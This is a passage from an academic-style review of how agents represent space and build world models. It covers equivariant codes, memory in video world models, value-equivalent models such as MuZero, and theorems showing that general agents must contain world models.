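Once an agent's actions give it coordinates for itself, it can use them to locate other things. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Geometric Representations of Objects via Interaction*, assume that an object moves only when the agent touches it. Their program learns a code $z_{\text{int}}$ for the agent and a code $z_{\text{ext}}$ for the object under three conditions:

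- When the agent moves by $a$, its code must change from $z_{\text{int}}$ to $z_{\text{int}}+a$.
- If the object didn't move, its code must stay the same.
- If the object moved, its old code must lie on the line between $z_{\text{int}}$ and $z_{\text{int}}+a$, because the agent must have run into it.

For example, if an agent at 2 on a line moves by 3 and displaces an object, it can conclude that the object was between 2 and 5. The program has to infer contact from its observations. A separate network learns to give similar codes to successive observations, and the program infers that the object moved when two codes differ by an unusually large amount.

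Reichlin and colleagues proved that if these conditions hold and different situations always get different codes, the codes equal the true positions plus a constant shift. The shift is the same for agent and object, so the codes give the correct distance between them but not the position of the whole scene. The agent on the rail faced the same limit when the lamp and its base moved together.

The proof assumes that each observation comes from only one possible situation. The ring violates this assumption, because its two white cells look identical but need different codes. The method therefore can't resolve this aliasing as a clone graph can, although it does supply distances that a clone graph lacks. Combining the two would be a natural next step. An equivariant code for the agent's pose is only a coordinate system, but it becomes a simple map once it also contains the positions of objects.

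### Objects that look the same after a turn

Aliasing also affects orientation. A square stool looks the same after a quarter turn, so a single picture can't show which way it faces. Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition*, train networks to split their code into a part for what an object is and a part for its pose. For a symmetric object, no single pose can satisfy the equivariance requirement. If a quarter turn $g$ leaves the picture $x$ unchanged, then

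$$\varphi(x)=\varphi(g\cdot x)=g\cdot\varphi(x)$$

so the pose would have to equal itself turned by 90°.

*Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers* (Pérez Rey, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) solves this by having the network output a set of poses. For the stool, the set could be 10°, 100°, 190° and 280°. A quarter turn only exchanges these angles, so the set stays the same. The network learns from pairs of pictures and the rotation between them, without receiving an object's absolute orientation.

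Each network was tested by applying the known rotation to the code of one picture and checking whether, out of a batch of 20 codes, the closest to the result was that of the correct second picture. Guessing would succeed about 5% of the time.

| Images | Rotations that leave an object unchanged | Success with one pose | Success with a set of poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns of arrows | 1 to 5 | 37% | 88% (5 poses) |
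| Furniture and other objects | 1 or 4 | 54% | 92% (4 poses) |
| Tetrahedron, cube and icosahedron | 12, 24 and 60 | 12% | 80% (80 poses) |

The set of poses has to be large enough: for the three solids, the success rate was 14% with 24 poses and 60% with 60 poses. The method can't represent a cylinder or a sphere exactly, because infinitely many rotations leave them unchanged.

The network outputs several possibilities, and an agent can find out which is correct by acting. It can walk round the stool until it sees a scratch on one leg, or keep track of its own turns after seeing the scratch once. In a perfectly symmetric room, it could also leave an object in one corner to distinguish that corner from the others. A clone graph represents the same kind of uncertainty when copies for two identical patches are active at once, and it contains the transitions needed to resolve that uncertainty.

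### Video models that look away and back

Since 2025, many researchers have built networks that predict video from an agent's actions or a camera's movements. If a camera turns away from a table and then back, such a network has to show the same table again. In a simple design, it predicts each new frame from a limited window of recent frames. Lillemark and colleagues describe how the network generates a new scene when the table drops out of that window.

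Common measures of video quality don't directly capture this failure, as *Echo-Memory* (2026) points out, so researchers have designed tests in which the camera leaves a place and returns. *MIND* (2026) defines the error as the squared difference between the frame $\hat f_t$ that the network predicts on its return and the frame $f_{t'}$ that it saw there before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}}=\|\hat f_t-f_{t'}\|_2^2$$

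This measure is sensible for objects that stay still, but it would penalise a network that correctly predicted that a ball had kept rolling in the meantime.

Several systems store past views and retrieve the relevant ones. *Mem-World* (2026) adds such a memory to a model for robot arms. The tests used 34 recordings in which the gripper temporarily hid an object or the camera on the robot's wrist swung away and back. Over 20 seconds of predicted video from the wrist camera, the model did 10% to 16% better than an earlier model, Ctrl-World, on four measures. Both models did considerably worse with the wrist camera than with a camera that viewed the scene from outside.

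This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the memory, because the two models may differ in other ways. *Echo-Memory* identifies the same problem across the field and compares types of memory under controlled conditions.

Other systems receive the camera's pose explicitly. *World in World* (2026) lists several ways of supplying it, including the raw pose, the rays of light that reach the camera, and a rough rendering of the scene's geometry. *AgiWorld* (2026) uses poses with real distances and generates video in five-second chunks. It stores the generated frames with their geometry and, for each new camera position, retrieves only what would be visible from there. If stored frames conflict, it prioritizes reliable geometry and earlier observations. The SLAPI robot does something similar once its confidence in an object's shape is high, and in both systems an early mistake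 can persist.

Lillemark and colleagues built the effects of movement into the agent's memory. In their three-dimensional test, an agent watches coloured blocks that drift around a room and bounce off the walls. The memory is a top-down grid with the agent at a fixed place. At each step, the network updates the part of the grid that the agent can see, then moves the whole grid to match the agent's action. If the agent turns right by 90°, a block three squares ahead becomes a block three squares to the left.

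The memory also contains several versions of the grid, each of which drifts at its own velocity $v$. A moving block can therefore continue on its way while the agent looks elsewhere. In simplified notation, the update is

$$h_{t+1}(v)=T_a^{-1}\,\psi(v)\,U\big(h_t(v),f_t\big)$$

where $U$ adds the new view $f_t$ to the memory $h_t$, $\psi(v)$ moves the contents at velocity $v$, and $T_a^{-1}$ undoes the agent's own movement.

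After watching 70 frames, the networks predicted the next 70 or 210 from the agent's actions alone. Their average squared errors were:

| Network | 70 frames | 210 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Grid that follows the agent's and the blocks' movements | 0.0006 | 0.0015 |
| Grid that follows only the agent's movements | 0.0076 | 0.0096 |
| Same network with neither built in | 0.0096 | 0.0126 |
| Video generator with a window of past frames | 0.0118 | 0.0217 |
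| Video generator with an added recurrent memory | 0.0226 | 0.0226 |
| Recurrent world model from DreamerV3 | 0.0164 | 0.0165 |

Adding a memory without spatial structure did not help the video generator. Building in the agent's movements reduced the error by about a fifth, and building in the blocks' movements as well reduced it by a further factor of about 13 over 70 frames. This doesn't mean that the agent's own movements matter less, because in the two-dimensional world of drifting digits, a memory that followed the digits but not the agent did no better than one that followed neither. Its error was 0.1234, compared with 0.0005 for a memory that followed both. A program that has lost track of its own position can't use an object's velocity to predict where the object will appear.

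A small network trained to read the blocks' positions from each model's internal state succeeded 96% of the time with the structured memory and less than 1% of the time with the two video generators. In a planning test, an agent used predicted views to approach a red block. It ended an average of 0.25 units from the ideal distance with the structured memory, 4.1 with the window-based video generator, and 6.2 with DreamerV3's model. The video generators' errors often occurred because their predictions contained a red block that wasn't there. The test had only eight episodes, but the differences are large.

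Both *AgiWorld* and the structured memory of Lillemark and colleagues reintroduce a map. *AgiWorld* stores geometry in a common coordinate frame, while the structured memory is an agent-centred grid that the network fills in by learning to predict. The generator that keeps only recent frames has no map and loses anything those frames no longer show.

However, these video models all already have the pose and don't need to recover it. A video generator's user can choose the camera's path, so the pose is exact. Lillemark and colleagues' agent turns by exactly 90° and has that angle available. A real robot would first have to estimate its movements, for example with SLAM, and each error would misalign the whole memory with the room.

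## Whether a capable agent can do without a world model

Most methods for recovering an agent's pose store some kind of map. An agent that didn't need a world model could avoid this work.

### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks argued that a robot can behave intelligently without a model because it can always consult the world directly. His laboratory at MIT built several robots in the 1980s to support this. One of them, Herbert, moved on wheels and used an arm to collect soda cans from people's offices. One routine drove it towards anything that looked like a table, and another lined it up with anything that looked like a can. When the wheels stopped, the arm reached out, and when something came between the fingers, the hand closed. Each routine responded to a change that another had made in the robot's situation, without any messages passing between them. Pengi similarly makes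 its second kick without a stored plan.

Rafiee and Sutton cite Brooks's work as showing that coherent behaviour can emerge without centralised representations. Herbert supports this for tasks in which a robot can sense what it needs at each step. But such a robot can't go back for a can it passed an hour ago. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, built in the same laboratory, could return to places, but it stored the landmarks it had passed and the links between them. Toto therefore still had a map, although the map was spread across its routines rather than kept in a central database.

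### Models that keep only reward and value

A less radical option is to keep a model but leave out everything that doesn't affect reward. DeepMind's program MuZero made this approach well known around 2020. It learns an internal state from which it predicts only the next reward, the expected total reward, and its own likely move. Its training doesn't require this state to resemble the board or the screen. MuZero matched the earlier program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero had been given the rules.

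Also in 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues stated a general condition for such models, called value equivalence. Take a set of policies $\pi$ and a set of value functions $v$, which say how much each state is worth. A model with rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde P$ is value equivalent to the true environment if, for every state $w$ and every $\pi$ and $v$ in these sets,

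$$\tilde r_\pi(w)+\gamma\sum_{w'}\tilde P_\pi(w'\mid w)\,v(w') \;=\; r_\pi(w)+\gamma\sum_{w'}P_\pi(w'\mid w)\,v(w')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. The model can be wrong about where the agent will end up, as long as it is right about what that is worth.

Suppose a door leads to room A or room B with equal probability. Room A is worth 10 and room B is worth 20, so going through the door is worth 15 on average. A model in which the door always leads to a third room, C, also worth 15, gives the same answer. Now add a second task, in which A is worth 0, B is worth 20 and C is worth 15. Going through the door is worth 10 on average in this task, but the model still predicts 15. The only probabilities that give the right answer for both tasks are one half for A, one half for B and zero for C, which are the true ones. A model can therefore leave out a lot if it is used for only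 one task, but each new task can rule out some of the simplifications.

Most current methods also learn an internal state, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats such "latent-space" models separately from models that predict observations. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that omits even more than MuZero does. It studies agents that write machine-learning programs and must decide which candidate to run, when one run can take hours. Other researchers have a language model predict how each program would perform. Lee and colleagues instead trained a model, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs to predict only which one would score higher. It was right on 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models. Using ForeCritic in three existing agents cut the average time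 per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, while average scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals or rose.

They also prove that predicting a program's run can't improve on the best direct choice, because the prediction uses only information the agent already has. Trying to predict everything can even lead the agent to choose the worse option. In their example, one program succeeds with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.3. Each run also logs ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries, each "yes" with probability 0.1 for the better program and 0.9 for the worse one. A model restricted to a single rate per program, fitted to all eleven results, gives about 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse one. The restriction is artificial, since a model with a separate rate for success would lead to the correct choice.

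This is good evidence that an agent with one recurring question can skip predicting the details, but weaker evidence that it needs no knowledge of how programs behave. ForeCritic starts from a language model with nine billion parameters, which may already contain such knowledge. All 26 tasks in the test also appeared in training, though ForeCritic's accuracy was 71.5% on pairs where neither program had appeared in training. Its answers would be of little use if the agent had to choose the program that used the least memory.

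### A theorem with a misleading title

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* what the theorem shows. Under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby count this policy as a model of the system. By Richens and colleagues' account, this is much less than a proof that control requires a model, though people often cite it as one.

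A policy can regulate a system while ignoring it completely. For example, a device that has to keep a door shut in changing winds could always push as hard as it can. Its policy is deterministic and it regulates the door perfectly, but its action is the same in every wind, so nobody could learn anything about the wind from that action.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result, about agents that can pursue many different goals. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, which the agent must reach immediately, at the next step, or eventually, and a goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The theorem makes these assumptions:

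- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the full state.
- The agent's policy is deterministic.
- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

Let $P$ be the probability that action $a$ takes the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$. Someone who knows only the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

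$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.2$, the error is at most 0.079 at depth 101 and 0.0079 at depth 10,001. The error is at most 0.079 even for an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate ($\delta=0.9$), if it does so up to depth 801. Rare transitions are harder to recover because the possible error can be large compared with their probability.

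The proof gives a procedure for finding the estimate. Suppose the agent in the corridor of four squares can always see which square it is on. Going east from square 2 takes it to square 3 with probability 0.9, and we want to find this number from its choices. We give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways, both of which require ten attempts at going east from square 2. It can start by going west, and then must reach square 3 in at most $k$ of the attempts. Or it can start by going east, and then must reach square 3 in more than $k$ of them. Its first move shows which option it prefers:

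| $k$ | Probability of at most $k$ successes | Probability of more than $k$ successes | First move of an optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.930 | east |
| 8 | 0.264 | 0.736 | east |
| 9 | 0.651 | 0.349 | west |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | west |

The choice switches at $k=9$, so the procedure estimates the probability as $(9-\tfrac12)/10=0.85$ without observing any of the attempts. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 90, which gives 0.895. An agent with $\delta=0.5$ could still go east at $k=9$, because 0.349 is more than half of 0.651, and the estimate from ten attempts would then be 0.95.

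We can't infer these probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate goals. If we ask the corridor agent to be on square 3 at the next step, it goes east whether that works 90% of the time or 60%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals places no limit on any transition probability, because the same policy could also be perfect in an environment where every action has the same effect.

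An agent with a simple aim still contains information about its world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for a single reward contains $n\log m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, unless the reward is the same everywhere. For the corridor that is four bits, one for each square, recording which way to go from there. Four bits are too few to also record how reliable the moves are.

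Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. With the deepest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. But the agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned transition probabilities and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model the researchers knew was there, and doesn't test whether agents trained without a model develop one.

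The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or that any part of it looks like one. An enormous table listing the right first move for every goal would contain the same information. The information could also take the form of a skill, which leaves open Hutto's charge that mastery of contingencies is a form of stored knowledge. But the theorem does count against the hope that a general agent can avoid learning how its world behaves. Herbert isn't a counterexample, because it did one job and nobody could give it a new goal.

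### Weaker assumptions, and the problem of observation

Later work relaxes most of the assumptions. Nayebi proves a version for agents that need only do well on average, not on every goal, and whose choices can be partly random. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent competent only with the actions its situation allows encodes a partial model of only those actions. This suits the sensorimotor approach, since such an agent need not know what would happen if it tried something its body can't do.

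*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always reaches at least half of the best success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. The paper also shows that goals with only two sequences are enough for deterministic agents. In the corridor, an optimal agent would rather attempt 21 successful steps in a row than one failure, because $0.9^{21}\approx0.109$ is more than 0.1. But it would rather attempt one failure than 22 successes in a row, because $0.9^{22}\approx0.098$ is less than 0.1. These two choices alone put the probability that a step succeeds between 0.897 and 0.901.

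The most important assumption for a naive agent is that it observes the full state. Cifuentes removes this assumption, and the theorem still holds even if every state looks the same, because the goals still refer to true states and an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In Nayebi's results for partial observability, which use goals about observations, the agent must predict its observations but need not recover the hidden dynamics.

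### Merging cells that look and act the same

The ring of white, red, white and red cells, whose opposite cells no experience can distinguish, shows the difference. Suppose the agent's motor is unreliable, so a step goes the intended way with probability 0.7 and the opposite way with probability 0.3:

| Cell | Colour | After a clockwise command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | white | cell 2 (0.7) or cell 4 (0.3) |
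| 2 | red | cell 3 (0.7) or cell 1 (0.3) |
| 3 | white | cell 4 (0.7) or cell 2 (0.3) |
| 4 | red | cell 1 (0.7) or cell 3 (0.3) |

Whatever the agent does, it still sees red after white and white after red, so we can merge cells 1 and 3 into one state, and cells 2 and 4 into another, without making any prediction worse. In general, it is safe to merge two world states $w$ and $w'$ if they produce the same observations and every action has the same probability of leading from them into each merged group $C$:

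$$\sum_{v\in C}T(w,a,v)=\sum_{v\in C}T(w',a,v)$$

A step from either white cell leads to the red group with probability 1. A system with four hidden states needs at most four core tests, by the $n$-tests theorem, but two are enough here.

The merged model doesn't contain the number 0.7. An agent could achieve every goal about colours just as well if its motor went the right way only half the time. A goal about cells does depend on the number. For example, the agent might have to bet on whether more than six of its next ten clockwise steps from cell 1 will end in cell 2. Cifuentes's theorem correctly implies that an agent that is good at such bets must encode the 0.7. But this agent could never learn the number from experience, because none of its observations depend on it, so someone would have to build it in.

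For an agent that learns only from its own actions and observations, the theorems therefore support a model of what it will observe if it acts in certain ways. Richens and colleagues also mention that if we assume an agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

The model an agent needs also depends on how it behaves. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish a model of how the environment responds to any actions from a model of what happens when a particular agent acts in it. In their example, a hidden bit is either 0 or 1. One action randomizes the bit and the other leaves it alone, and the agent gets an unreliable reading of it after each step. If the agent can leave the bit alone indefinitely, its readings can produce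 infinitely many different degrees of belief. But if it always randomizes the bit again after leaving it alone once or twice, it gets at most three readings before the next randomization, and only seven degrees of belief are possible.

A model that covers only an agent's habitual actions can be small and still predict perfectly until the agent changes its habits. This limit also applies to a model learned within the sensorimotor habitat, the set of paths that an agent actually follows. Such a model may treat situations as the same even though a new action would have different results in them, so an agent that tries new actions needs information that its habitual ones did not provide.

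### A new arm or a new sensor

Richens and colleagues assume fixed sets of actions and states, so their theorem doesn't cover an agent whose body changes. Such changes provide a separate argument for world states, because if an agent knows its surroundings only through its own movements, a new body could make that knowledge useless.

On the rail, with the base at 4 and the lamp at 7, the agent's table gives readings of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 50 for commands 0 to 4. Suppose a repair doubles how far the arm extends for each command. The actual readings are now 10, 50, 50, 10 and about 4, so three of the table's five entries are wrong, and the entry for command 2 is right only by coincidence. In a world-state model, the designer has to change one number, the distance the arm extends per command.

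A defender of the sensorimotor approach can reply that its agent doesn't have to start again either. Command 1 now does what command 2 used to do, and command 2 does what command 4 used to do. Once the agent discovers this rule, it can apply it to its tables for every other lamp position, just as Terekhov and O'Regan's agent applied one function to many scenes. But no old entry covers commands 3 and 4, which now take the arm further than it has ever been. The world-state model can predict the light readings at those positions because it includes the formula for how light falls off with distance.

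In *Discovering Latent States for Model Learning*, Hemion makes the broader claim that very different sensors and motors could take part in the same contingency and so produce the same perception. For instance, the rail agent could find the lamp by rolling its base instead of extending its arm, and the light would rise and fall in the same way. Bach-y-Rita's blind users, who learned to perceive objects through vibrations on the skin, offer some support. But they needed practice, and Stratton's movements were laborious when he first put on his inverting lens. These cases show that people can relearn, but not that their old knowledge carries over without practice. There is less evidence for robots. Khetarpal and colleagues tie their most reusable affordances to the robot's body and leave changing bodies to future work.

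World-state models depend on the body too. In a POMDP, the observation function describes the agent's sensors and the transition function describes what its motors do, so an agent with a new camera or new wheels must relearn part of the model. It keeps what it has learned about the layout of its surroundings. This is an advantage in a large building, where the layout takes much longer to learn than the effect of new wheels.

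A new sensor can also separate states that were previously safe to merge. If the agent on the ring gets a detector for a charging pad in cell 3, it has to split its white state in two and learn how often its motor slips. A designer who had given it all four cells would only have to add the pad. The sensorimotor reply is convincing here, because the agent could not have learned about the four cells without the detector.

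### Other viewpoints and shared knowledge

An agent may also need to work out what another agent can see or reach. Suppose a second agent stands at position 9 on the rail and faces the same way as the first. With allocentric positions, the first agent can calculate that the lamp at 7 is two units behind the second. Agent-centred positions work just as well. The lamp is three units ahead of the first agent and the second agent is five units ahead, so the lamp's position relative to the second agent is $3-5=-2$. If the second agent faced a different way, the first would also have to allow for the rotation.

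In the sensorimotor version of this calculation, the agent predicts what it would sense after moving to the other agent's place. To do this, it must combine movements in an order it has never tried, which an agent that has only stored sequences of interactions cannot do. It must also know where the other agent is and keep track of this when the other is out of sight, so errors in path integration are again a problem. Even then, it has predicted only what its own sensors would pick up. To predict what the other agent will do, it must estimate what that agent observes, and it needs what Baltieri and colleagues call an agent model, which predicts actions from observations.

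Sharing knowledge is harder, because "extend the arm by three" is useful only to an agent with the same arm and its base in the same place, whereas "the lamp is at 7" is useful to every agent that knows its own position on the rail. Agents can get round this by referring to things they can all find, as in "three units past the charging socket". That needs no coordinates for the whole rail, but it describes the lamp's place independently of any agent, so it is a small piece of allocentric description.

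Nayebi's results suggest another reply. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memories must encode the same distinctions under different labels, so a dictionary between them exists. But the proof doesn't show how to find the dictionary from the agents' conversation, and it applies only if both agents face the same tests with the same actions and observations, which agents with different bodies don't. Even where dictionaries are possible, ten agents would need 45 to translate between every pair. With a common frame, each agent only has to learn how its own description relates to that frame.
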